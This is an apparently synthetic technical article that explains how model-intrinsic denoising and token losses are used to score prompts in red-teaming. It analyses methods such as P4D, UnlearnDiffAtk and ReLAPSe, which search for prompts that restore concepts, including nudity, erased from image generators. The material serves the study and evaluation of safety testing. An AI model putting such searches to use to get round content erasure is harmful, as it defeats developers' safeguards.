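# Using a generative model's own loss as a score in adversarial testing

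## Background: model losses and the jobs a test score must do

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new images or text. Its developers train it by reducing a loss, a number that is low when the model predicts the training examples well and high when it predicts them badly. After training, anyone who can run the model and read its internal predictions can compute the loss on an image or text of their choosing. People who test models for unsafe behaviour use it to guide a search for inputs that make the model misbehave, to decide whether an attack worked, and to estimate how much the model still retains of its training data or of material its developer tried to remove. A model-intrinsic loss is any loss computed from the generative model's own predictions, with no outside judge.

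The loss calculation is exact, but it measures how well the model predicts. Testers nearly always want to know something else, such as what the model will draw or write when prompted.

### How a diffusion model learns

Many text-to-image generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out a training recipe that later systems adapted. Take a training image $x_0$. Pick a noise level $t$ at random, from 1 to 1,000 in their experiments. Draw random noise $\epsilon$, an independent bell-curve value for every number in the image, and mix the two:

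$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost one to almost zero as $t$ rises. On their schedule, the image is multiplied by about 0.95 and the noise by 0.32 at level 100. By level 500 these factors are 0.28 and 0.96, and at level 1,000 almost none of the image remains. The network receives the mixture and the level and estimates the noise. The training program squares the difference between the estimate and the true noise, adjusts the network's weights to reduce it, and repeats the process with another image. To generate an image, the system starts with pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time.

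For a model that also takes a text prompt, the denoising loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with its weights $\theta$, $x_t$ is the noisy image, $t$ is the noise level and $c$ is the prompt. The double bars with the square mean: take the difference at every position, square it, add up. Dividing by the number of positions turns the sum into a mean squared error, and on that scale a network that always answered "zero" would score 1, since the noise has a variance of one. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws. In training, the draws cover images, noise levels and noise. A tester who computes $L$ for one chosen picture keeps the picture fixed and averages over the rest, so the result depends on which noise levels the tester picked and on how many draws.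 Ho and colleagues also dropped the level-by-level weights that would have tied the sum more closely to likelihood, because the pictures came out better without them.

Later systems differ from this recipe, but the idea is much the same. Many compress the image and add noise to the compressed version, called the latent. Flow-matching models, which are closely related, predict the noise minus the clean image. The tester knows the clean image and can add it to this prediction to estimate the noise.

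### The empty prompt and guidance

Testers often want to know how much a prompt contributed, which requires a model that can also predict without one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network for both cases. During training they randomly replace the condition $c$ with a blank marker, $\varnothing$, so the network also learns to denoise without information about the content. Text-to-image models use an empty prompt as the blank marker. The conditional improvement, $L(\varnothing) - L(c)$, is the amount by which the denoising loss falls when the model gets a prompt instead of the empty one, with the same image and noise used for both losses, and it is positive when the prompt helps.

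Ho and Salimans wanted the blank marker for a different purpose, which was to make pictures follow their condition more closely. At each step of generation their method, classifier-free guidance, combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)$$

With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary prompted prediction, and a larger $w$ exaggerates the change the prompt makes. The scale varies between authors. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) uses $1+w$ as the weight, so 0 ignores the prompt, 1 gives the ordinary prediction and anything above 1 pushes away from the unprompted one. Guidance is used to generate pictures and is usually left out of the loss. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) trains an image generator on a score computed from the generator's own denoising errors, with guidance off when computing the errors and on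 when making the pictures. The score and the picture therefore come from somewhat different predictors, even within one model.

### Reconstruction error and token loss

Reconstruction error is the distance between an image and the model's attempt to reproduce it. In its simplest form, it is the denoising loss multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that predicting the noise and predicting the clean image are equivalent, because given the noisy image, a guess at one determines a guess at the other. Solving the mixing formula for $x_0$ shows that the squared error in the image equals the squared error in the noise times $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$. On the schedule above, that factor is about 0.11 at level 100 and about 12 at level 500, so the same error in the noise produces roughly a hundred times more squared error in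 the image at the higher level. A tester can also find the starting noise from which the model would regenerate the image (a step known as inversion), run the generator forward from there, and compare the result with the original. Errors from every step then accumulate, and the conversion above no longer holds.

Language models have a simpler loss. Such a model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. For a chosen text $y$ after a prompt $x$, the token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text:

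$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. If a reply has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the whole reply has probability 0.05 and a loss of about 3.0, or 1.5 per token. Longer texts accumulate more loss, so testers often divide by the length. The calculation has no random noise to average over. However, it feeds the model the chosen text, so the tenth token's probability assumes that the first nine are already in place, even though the model might never have written those nine on its own.

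### What testers want to establish

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". An auditor instead checks whether the system meets a stated requirement, and may well use red-teaming to look for a counterexample.

One such requirement comes from concept erasure, also known as unlearning, in which a developer changes a trained image model so that it no longer produces a named object, style or kind of content. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write prompts that bring erased concepts back. According to the paper, an erased model should, in principle, neither recognise the concept nor reproduce it. These two demands need different evidence. A low loss on a photograph of a church is, at best, evidence that the model still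 recognises churches. To show that it can still reproduce them, a tester has to get it to generate an image of one.

Adversarial tests usually report the attack success rate as their main result. This is the share of test cases in which an external judge finds the unwanted output. The judge examines the finished picture or reply and may be a person, an image classifier, another language model or a crude program that searches for a phrase. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the judge as a function $J$ that returns 1 or 0 for each response. They distinguish it from an ideal standard $s$, such as the ruling of an expert applying the written policy. Testers want to draw conclusions about $s$, but they only have the results of $J$.

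The reported success rate also depends on how successes are counted. Kolton and colleagues sample several prompts for each case and count the case as a success if the classifier flags the picture from any of them. With ten independent tries per case, an attack that works one time in ten would succeed in about 65% of cases.

### Three jobs for a score

Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the scorer that an attack uses to search for a good prompt from the judge that later decides whether the attack succeeded. One program may do both jobs, but they have different requirements, and comparing whole models has further requirements.

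A search score is a number that an attack or a training procedure tries to raise (a loss is negated first). It is used to compare candidates for one target on one model, so only their order matters. The order can contain some errors, because the search tries many candidates and a judge can discard the failures afterwards. A verdict is a decision that one particular output does or does not show the behaviour, and a score can provide it only if some cut-off means the same thing in every case. A measurement attaches a number to a model, as when an auditor concludes that one erased model has retained more than another. Here the model varies too, and two models may differ in how well they predict images of any kind, whether or not the images show what was erased.

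A score can guide a search well but still be useless for deciding whether a prompt succeeded. Suppose a developer has erased churches from an image model, and a tester tries to bring them back by searching for prompts that lower the loss on a photograph of an ornate cathedral. (The figures here are invented.) The first prompt gives a loss of 0.20, and the model draws a field. The search eventually finds a prompt with a loss of 0.15, and the model draws a church. The tester then repeats the search with a photograph of a white chapel under a clear sky. The first prompt gives a loss of 0.08, and the model draws only sky. A later prompt gives 0.05, and the model draws a church. Lowering the loss led to a church in both searches, but no single cut-off separates the successes from the failures. A cut-off of 0.10, for example, would accept the chapel prompt that failed and reject the cathedral prompt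 that succeeded. Only the prompt changed within each search, but the two searches used different photographs, and a plain picture may be easier to denoise.

A score can also be accurate without guiding the search. A classifier may correctly return "no" for each of the first thousand prompts, but that gives the search no information about which prompt came closest to a "yes".

### Why testers want a loss, and whether it is "verifiable"

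A loss gives that hint because it is continuous, so a slightly better prompt can get a slightly better number. It also needs no labels, whereas Lee and colleagues point out that the usual external rewards for image generators need human annotations or additional networks. A tester who has the model's weights can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, just as training computes it with respect to the weights, and so find which small change to the input would lower the loss fastest. For text, the gradient is only a guide, because a word can't be changed by a small amount, only replaced with another.

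The other selling point is low computation, which depends on the set-up. Kolton and colleagues score a prompt against a reference image, a fixed picture of the target concept, without generating anything. They use 12 noise levels, each with and without the prompt, so a score takes at most 24 runs of the network. Lee and colleagues score images that their model has just made, using eight noise draws at each of five levels, again with and without the prompt. Scoring an image therefore takes 80 runs, while making it takes ten guided steps, or about 20 runs. Their method saves labels and extra models but not computation.

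Using gradients raises a separate concern that predates this kind of testing. Before classifier-free guidance, researchers steered diffusion models with the gradient of an image classifier. Ho and Salimans observed that one could interpret this as an adversarial attack on the classifier, and asked whether the images scored well on classifier-based quality metrics simply for that reason. The same concern applies whenever researchers judge a search by the score that guided it.

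Some recent work borrows terms from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In work on language models, a verifiable reward comes from a check that a program can carry out by rule, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known solution or whether a piece of code passes its tests.

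Kolton's and Lee's teams both train with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for the same prompt or instruction and computes a reward for each. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by a standard deviation, which is calculated over the group in Kolton's description and over the whole batch in Lee's. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, so a reward matters only relative to the others in its group.

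Kolton and colleagues call the noise-prediction loss "a verifiable and model-intrinsic signal". It is verifiable in the sense that anyone with the same weights, image, noise and noise levels will get the same number, up to rounding. The maths check has a further advantage, because its rule tests what the trainer wants, or something very close to it. A rule can be exact and still test the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a standard that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any program could apply that standard without error, but it would have no bearing on safety.

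Kolton and colleagues decide whether an attack succeeded by running style, object and nudity classifiers on the generated pictures, not by using the loss. Their diffusion model stays fixed while the prompt-writing model learns, so the loss is always computed with the same weights. Lee and colleagues compute the reward with the current weights of the generator they are training, so the scoring model changes during training. Whether a loss is "verifiable" in the fuller sense depends on what can change it besides the concept or prompt the tester has in mind.

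## What the denoising loss measures

Researchers treat the denoising loss as more than a prediction error because a proof connects it to likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to an image. (Strictly, likelihood here is a probability density, because diffusion models treat image values as continuous.) If the connection were exact, a low loss would mean that the image is probable under the model. But the proof depends on conditions, and the losses that testers compute usually don't meet some of them.

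### From loss to likelihood

A diffusion model makes a picture in many small steps, and countless different sequences of noisy images could end in the same picture. The picture's exact probability is the total over all of these sequences, which nobody can compute. Ho and colleagues use a standard substitute, the variational bound. They take sequences made by adding noise to the finished picture, which are easy to produce. At each step they compare the model's guess at the slightly cleaner image with the answer that someone holding the finished picture could work out. Both are bell curves, and with their widths fixed, the mismatch depends only on the squared distance between their centres. That distance is the error in the predicted noise times a known factor. Adding up the steps gives

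$$-\log p(x_0) \;\le\; \sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 + C, \qquad w_t = \frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that step $t$ adds, $\alpha_t$ is $1-\beta_t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the fresh noise that the sampler adds at that step during generation. $C$ covers the remaining terms, including the one for the last step, from the faintest noise level to the finished picture. The right-hand side sets a lower limit on the image's probability, but a large value doesn't prove that the image is improbable, because the bound may be loose.

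The weights vary widely. With $\sigma_t^2$ set to $\beta_t$, one of the two choices Ho and colleagues tried, $w_t$ is about 0.074 at level 10, 0.010 at level 100 and 0.0055 at level 500. The same error therefore counts about 13 times as much at level 10 as at level 500.

Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show where this pattern comes from (the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the same bound with its sign reversed). They describe each noise level by its log signal-to-noise ratio, $\lambda = \log\big(\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$, which is high when the image is nearly clean and falls as noise takes over. With infinitely fine steps, the bound becomes

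$$-\log p(x_0) \;\le\; \tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_\lambda,\lambda)\rVert^2\,d\lambda + C$$

so equal stretches of $\lambda$ count equally. The noise schedule drops out, apart from its two end points.

The ordinary, unweighted training loss samples the numbered levels evenly, so it weights them differently from the bound. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, $\lambda$ runs from about 9.2 at level 1 to about −10.1 at level 1,000. The first hundred levels cover more than a third of that distance, so they get more than a third of the weight in the bound, compared with a tenth in the ordinary loss.

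This choice improved the pictures but lowered the likelihood somewhat. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, encoding each value of a test image took at most 3.70 bits with the model trained on the bound and at most 3.75 with the model trained on the unweighted loss. (Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.) But the second model had a far better FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. Its FID was 3.17, compared with 13.51 for the first model.

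Kingma and Gao also work out the implied weighting for other common losses. Noise prediction on the widely used "cosine" schedule has a weight proportional to $\text{sech}(\lambda/2)$, which peaks where signal and noise are equal and drops to about 16% of the peak at $\lambda = \pm 5$. Flow matching has a weight of $e^{-\lambda/2}$, which keeps rising as the noise increases. They prove that if the weight never falls as noise increases, the loss equals, up to a constant, an average of variational bounds for noisy copies of the image. A flow-matching loss therefore still reflects likelihood, though mostly the likelihood of noisy images. The cosine noise-prediction loss doesn't meet this condition, so it has no such guarantee.

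### High noise and low noise

The error measures different things at different noise levels. Ho and colleagues had a model denoise the same noisy image several times, and repeated this at various noise levels. The results differed only in fine detail when the image was lightly noised, and shared only large-scale features when it was heavily noised. The error at a high noise level therefore depends mostly on how well the model predicts layout, broad colour and the general kind of scene, and the error at a low level on how well it predicts texture and grain.

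Much of the likelihood comes from detail that people can't see. For their CIFAR-10 model that produced the best pictures, Ho and colleagues split the code length into 1.78 bits per value for everything down to the faintest noise level and 1.97 bits for the remainder. The remainder, more than half of the code, corrects a typical error of 0.95 on a colour scale from 0 to 255, which is too small to notice.

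A prompt probably matters most at intermediate noise levels. At the highest levels, the input is almost entirely noise, so a network can come close to predicting the added noise by returning its input. At the lowest levels, the outlines are already visible, and a prompt such as "a dog" does little to help the network separate faint noise from fur.

### The diffusion classifier

Two teams tested how much a prompt matters by turning the loss into an image classifier, in papers that appeared in the same month: Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. The method takes one image and a list of candidate prompts $c_1, \dots, c_n$, such as "a photo of a beagle" and "a photo of a pug". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each prompt given the image:

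$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x \mid c_j)}$$

If every candidate is equally likely beforehand, the $p(c)$ terms cancel. Nobody can compute $p(x \mid c)$, so both teams put the negative of the denoising loss in place of its logarithm. In Li and colleagues' version, with the unweighted loss, this gives

$$p(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-L(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-L(c_j)}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{\,L(c_i)-L(c_j)}}$$

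The second form contains only differences between losses, so any term that is the same for every prompt cancels, including the part of $C$ that doesn't depend on the prompt. To classify the image, the program picks the prompt with the lowest loss.

The results were good for models that nobody had trained to classify. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Li and colleagues got 61.4% with Stable Diffusion 2.0, an openly available text-to-image model. By comparison, a small version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, got 58.2%, and a much larger relative of CLIP got 76.8%. Clark and Jaini got 61.9% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 62.7% with Google's Imagen. So when the image and the model are both fixed, the loss carries information about what the image shows.

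The middle noise levels provide most of the information about how well a prompt fits an image. When Li and colleagues classified photographs of pet breeds using one noise level at a time, accuracy was highest around level 500. Clark and Jaini found that Imagen classified badly at very low noise. They also tested Imagen's super-resolution stages, which sharpen a small picture into a large one. These stages already have the small picture as input, so their loss is low almost regardless of the prompt, and the first of them classified only 16.1% of ImageNet images correctly.

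The evidence is mixed on whether the weights from the likelihood bound make the best classifier, even though the derivation starts from likelihood. With a model trained only on ImageNet categories, Li and colleagues got 77.5% accuracy from the unweighted loss and 71.6% from the variational bound. Clark and Jaini found the opposite order for Imagen on Caltech-101, another set of labelled photographs, with 56.1% unweighted and 62.0% with the likelihood weights. A weighting they made by hand, which shifts weight towards the noisier levels, reached 68.9%. For Stable Diffusion, all three weightings scored between 71.4% and 73.0%. Li and colleagues also left the choice between squared and absolute error to be made for each dataset, although absolute error does not appear in the derivation above. Both teams adjusted the score until it recognised images well, which is a sensible way to build a classifier,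 but the adjusted score no longer has the likelihood interpretation.

The probabilities also depend on the list of candidate labels, because they sum to one over that list. A photograph of a boat can therefore get a high probability for "cat" when the only options are "cat" and "dog".

The denoising loss measures how much a prompt helps to predict the image, so a false prompt can have a lower loss than a true one. Clark and Jaini rendered scenes with two coloured objects and used Imagen to choose between prompts such as "a yellow sphere" and "a gray sphere", where the other object was gray. Imagen often chose the prompt with the larger object's colour. They suggest that at high noise, knowing the colour of a large region helps with denoising even if the prompt attaches that colour to the wrong shape. Accuracy was 100% when both prompts described both objects in full, but fell to 73% when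 each prompt described one shape and only the colour differed.

### Conditional improvement

The classifier compares prompts with each other. The conditional improvement, $L(\varnothing) - L(c)$, compares a single prompt with the empty one, so it needs no list of rivals. Replacing each log-likelihood with its negative loss, as before, gives

$$L(\varnothing) - L(c) \;\approx\; \log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x) = \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c)$$

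The equality on the right is Bayes' rule again. The prompt changes the probability of the image by the same factor as the image changes the probability of the prompt. The logarithm of this factor is called the pointwise mutual information. It should be close to zero for a vague prompt such as "a picture", which suits almost any image, because seeing a particular image hardly changes the prompt's probability.

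The weak step is the approximation sign. Write $B(c)$ for the properly weighted bound under a prompt and $g(c)$ for its gap, the amount by which $B(c)$ exceeds the true $-\log p(x \mid c)$. Define $B(\varnothing)$ and $g(\varnothing)$ in the same way for the empty prompt. Then

$$\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x) = \big[B(\varnothing) - B(c)\big] - \big[g(\varnothing) - g(c)\big]$$

Neither gap can be negative, but their difference can have either sign, and its size is unknown. Suppose that $B(\varnothing)$ is 1,000 nats (units of natural logarithm) and $B(c)$ is 990. The prompt appears to make the image 10 nats more probable. But if the gaps are 30 and 5, the true values of $-\log p$ are 970 and 985, and the prompt has made the image 15 nats *less* probable. The difference between the two upper bounds therefore doesn't bound the true difference, and it is a good estimate only if the gaps are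 about equal. Lee and colleagues, whose reward uses this contrast, acknowledge this and offer the link to likelihood only as motivation.

There is some reason to hope the gaps are similar, since both predictions come from the same network and concern the same image. This reason is weaker after concept erasure, because the developer has deliberately changed the model's predictions under certain prompts while trying to leave the others alone. An unweighted loss introduces a further discrepancy because it isn't the bound.

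For one image and one model, as in a search against a fixed reference image, $L(\varnothing)$ is constant, so ranking prompts by conditional improvement gives the same order as ranking them by plain loss. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, reduce the classifier formula to the plain loss when they search for prompts against erased models, while Kolton and colleagues compute the loss both with and without the prompt. Subtracting $L(\varnothing)$ matters when the image or the model changes, because it removes an amount that the losses with and without the prompt share.

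Subtracting one error from the other doesn't remove a factor that multiplies both. An image with more detail may have larger errors with or without the prompt. Suppose one image has an error of 0.200 without the prompt and 0.190 with it, and a second has 0.400 and 0.380. The conditional improvement is 0.010 for the first and 0.020 for the second, although the prompt removed 5% of the error in both. Lee and colleagues use the difference of the logarithms, $\log L(\varnothing) - \log L(c)$, which is 0.051 for each. This score doesn't grow merely because the image is harder, but it can no longer be read directly as a difference of log-likelihoods.

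### Shared and separate noise

All of these formulas average over infinitely many draws of noise, but a tester can use only a few. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, and two prompts, one naming that breed and one naming the similar-looking Samoyed. For either prompt, the error varied widely from one noise draw to the next, but the difference between the two prompts' errors was much steadier when both used the same draw.

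In a made-up example, one image has a true mean squared error of 0.200 under the empty prompt, 0.190 under prompt A and 0.196 under prompt B. The tester estimates each error from 12 draws of noise and noise level, first using the same 12 draws for all three prompts and then a fresh set for each.

| | True average | Shared draws | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.203 |
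| Prompt A | 0.190 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Prompt B | 0.196 | 0.201 | 0.192 |
| Improvement from A | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Improvement from B | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

The shared draws happened to be hard, which raised all three errors by about the same amount. The improvements are therefore nearly right, even though each individual loss is too high. With separate draws, prompt A got a hard set and prompt B an easy one, so B appears to be the better prompt.

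Such reversals needn't be rare. Suppose that a single draw shifts all three errors together with a standard deviation of 0.020, and also shifts each one individually with a standard deviation of 0.002. With 12 separate draws per prompt, the tester would rank B above A about 23% of the time. With 12 shared draws, this would almost never happen. Here, a single shared draw does as well as about 100 separate ones. Clark and Jaini measured a similar saving, about a hundredfold, when they classified images from CIFAR-100 (100 categories of small photographs) with Imagen.

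Both teams further reduce computation by dropping unlikely classes early. Clark and Jaini score each class at least 20 times, then discard it if a paired statistical test shows that it scores clearly worse than the current best class. This reduces computation by another factor of eight to ten. Even so, Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet image with Stable Diffusion at its default resolution.

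Sharing draws makes the estimates most reliable for comparing prompts, because the network receives the same noisy image each time and only the prompt changes. Two different images can share noise, but the noisy images still differ, so the errors tend to be less correlated. Two models with latents of different shapes can't share the noise at all. A tester who compares images or models therefore needs more draws for the same precision.

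How much extra draws help depends on which noise levels they come from. Li and colleagues tried concentrating on a few levels near 500, where a single level had worked best. Accuracy improved slowly as they added draws, and levels spaced evenly over the whole range did better. They suspect that the narrow choice biases the estimate of the bound, which averaging over more draws can't correct.

### From tiny gaps to near-certainty

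It is also easy to get the scale of the loss wrong in the classifier formula. The squared norm in the formula is a sum over the elements of the latent, whereas the errors in the table are averages over them. For a picture 512 pixels square, the early Stable Diffusion models work on a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so the sum is 16,384 times the average.

With averages, prompts A and B differ by 0.006, and the formula gives A a probability of 50.15%. With sums, the difference is 0.006 × 16,384, or about 98, and the odds in favour of A are $e^{98}$ to one, a 43-digit number. On the summed scale, an average gap of 0.00028 per element is enough for 99% confidence. That is smaller than the sampling error in the example, where the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of about 0.0008 even with 12 shared draws. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the summed odds by more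 than half a million.

Using the proper weights wouldn't make the odds less extreme. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, those weights add up to nearly ten, while the unweighted average has a total weight of one, so a gap that was the same at every noise level would produce even more extreme odds. Such odds would be justified if the model described images perfectly and the bounds were tight, because thousands of elements can hold a lot of evidence. But real models are slightly wrong everywhere, and small errors add up over the elements just as evidence does.

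Clark and Jaini found that probabilities computed this way were poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence didn't match how often the answer was right. One remedy is to divide the losses by a constant fitted on a small set of labelled images. Clark and Jaini got better-calibrated confidence by ignoring the size of the losses and counting how many runs of the network it took to eliminate the other candidates. A tester can rank candidates by loss without calibration, but a claim such as "the model is 99% sure that this is a church" requires it.

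### High likelihood, bad pictures

Even if a tester could overcome these difficulties and compute the exact likelihood, it wouldn't determine what the model draws. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, argued that for data with many dimensions, such as images, average log-likelihood and the visual quality of samples are largely independent.

A deliberately bad model makes the case. Start with an excellent image generator that assigns probability $p(x)$ to each image. Build a second one that runs the excellent generator 1% of the time and emits pure noise the other 99%. If $n(x)$ is the probability of an image under the noise source, the second model's likelihood is

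$$q(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,n(x) \;\ge\; 0.01\,p(x)$$

and taking logarithms gives $\log q(x) \ge \log p(x) - \log 100$. The loss in log-likelihood is at most 4.6 nats per image, however large the image is. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, that comes to about 0.002 bits per value. Ho and colleagues' two models differed by 0.05 bits per value, more than 20 times as much, and the one with the worse likelihood drew the better pictures.

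Good pictures don't guarantee a high likelihood either. A program that replays its training images produces flawless pictures but assigns almost no probability to a new photograph. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) warns that judging a model by visual quality can be misleading. It also credits Theis and colleagues with the point that a model can get the proportions of different kinds of image completely wrong and still have a high likelihood.

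Testers of erased models often care about proportions. Suppose one model draws a church every time it is given the prompt "a church", while another draws a church in one of every hundred attempts and a field in the rest. If their churches are equally good, their log-likelihoods on a photograph of a church differ by at most 4.6 nats. Spread over 16,384 latent elements, that is at most 0.00028 per element, well within the sampling error of the 12-draw example. A tester who ran each model a few hundred times and counted the churches would easily see the difference.

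## Searching for prompts that revive an erased concept

A model with a concept erased usually draws something else when a tester types the concept's name, but another prompt might still bring the concept back. The tester can search for such a prompt by comparing the model's denoising loss on a reference image under different candidates. Only the prompt changes between comparisons, as when a diffusion model is used to classify a single image.

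### Two targets for the prediction

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, built one of the first automatic searches of this kind, called P4D. It needs the original model as well as the erased one. The original model draws a picture from a prompt $c$ that produces the concept. P4D adds noise to that picture and looks for a new prompt $c'$ under which the erased model predicts the same noise as the original model does under $c$:

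$$L_{\text{match}}(c') = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,c')\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the weights after erasure. If the two models make the same predictions from the same noisy image, they should generate similar images.

UnlearnDiffAtk, the search by Zhang and colleagues, does without the original model. It treats the erased model as a diffusion classifier and looks for the prompt to which that classifier gives the highest probability, given the reference image. A classifier needs rival prompts to compare against, and Zhang and colleagues remove them with an inequality that separates the loss of the new prompt from the losses of the rivals. They then drop the rivals' part as "independent of attack variable". In fact the inequality isn't needed, because for any fixed list of rivals $c_j$,

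$$\sum_j e^{L(c')-L(c_j)} = e^{L(c')}\sum_j e^{-L(c_j)}$$

and the last sum stays constant during the search. Whichever rivals the tester picks, the best prompt is the one with the lowest ordinary denoising loss, $L(c') = \mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,c')\rVert^2$. So the classifier idea has no effect on the search. UnlearnDiffAtk never checks whether its prompt describes the picture better than some unrelated prompt would, only whether it does better than the candidates before it.

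P4D therefore aims at the original model's prediction, and UnlearnDiffAtk at the noise that the tester really added. With many pictures of the concept, the two targets should give similar rankings. Let $m(x_t)$ be the best possible prediction for someone who sees the noisy image and knows that it shows the concept, and let $f(x_t)$ be the erased model's prediction under the new prompt. Averaged over pictures of the concept and over noise,

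$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-f\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-m\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert m-f\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the prompt. The second is P4D's loss, provided that the original model predicts $m$.

This equation no longer holds for a single picture. Anyone who knows the picture can subtract it from the mixture and recover the noise exactly, so a prompt achieves the lowest possible true-noise loss by making the model predict that particular picture, including its background. P4D's target contains only what the original model could guess from the noisy image and the prompt, so it should depend somewhat less on the picture's incidental details.

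The experiments don't settle which target is better, since their results conflict and the searches differed in more than their targets. Chin and colleagues adapted an earlier prompt optimiser, PEZ, to match the true noise using only the erased model. They tested it on ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which retrains Stable Diffusion to avoid a concept, in this case nudity. PEZ found working prompts in 26.59% of cases, and the two versions of P4D in 50.65% and 47.19%. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order in their own test against ESD, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 76.05% of cases and P4D in 69.71%. UnlearnDiffAtk was also faster, at about 26 minutes per prompt compared with 35 for P4D. But Chin and colleagues removed every prompt that already worked without an attack, while Zhang and colleagues counted those prompts as successes.

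P4D also supplements its loss with a comparison of finished pictures. Every 50 steps of a 3,000-step search guided by the loss, it has the erased model generate a picture from the current prompt. Out of up to 60 such prompts, it keeps the one whose picture most resembles the original.

### The reward in ReLAPSe

Both of these searches start again from scratch for each new case. Kolton and colleagues instead train a language model to write the prompts, so that what it learns from one picture might help with the next. Their reward for a prompt $y_i$ is its conditional improvement on a reference image, averaged over 12 noise levels $t_k$:

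$$R(y_i) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12}\Big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_{t_k},t_k,\varnothing)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_{t_k},t_k,y_i)\rVert^2\Big)$$

The language model writes eight prompts for the same instruction, and GRPO compares their rewards.

Kolton and colleagues train the language model in two ways. In the per-instance version, they train it on one reference image, so the training amounts to a search for a prompt for that image. In the shared version, they train one language model on the entire set of reference images, and it learns to write prompts for all of them.

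### Why the empty prompt drops out

For one image and one model, the conditional improvement ranks prompts in the same order as the plain loss. GRPO also uses the distances between the rewards, but the empty-prompt error may drop out of those too. Suppose that all eight prompts share the same image, noise and noise levels. The empty-prompt error is then the same number for each of them. Call it $U$, and write $L_i$ for the average error under prompt $i$, so that $R_i = U - L_i$. The average reward is $\bar R = U - \bar L$, and

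$$R_i - \bar R = (U - L_i) - (U - \bar L) = \bar L - L_i$$

A constant doesn't affect the standard deviation either, so the advantage, the number that GRPO actually trains on, is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\text{std}(R)} = -\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\text{std}(L)}$$

$U$ no longer appears. Here is an invented group of four prompts, scored first with an empty-prompt error of 0.206 and then with 0.150.

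| Prompt | Error with prompt | Reward if $U$ = 0.206 | Reward if $U$ = 0.150 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.016 | −0.040 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.012 | −0.044 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.010 | −0.046 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.006 | −0.050 | −1.39 |

In the first case every prompt helps the model, and in the second every prompt is worse than no prompt, but the training update is the same. Kolton and colleagues write that the advantages "explicitly reward prompts that uncover suppressed conditional capabilities" because the reward measures improvement over the unprompted baseline. This can't be right when the draws are shared, because the baseline then has no effect on the advantages. The language model learns to prefer the best prompt in each group, whether or not it beats the empty prompt.

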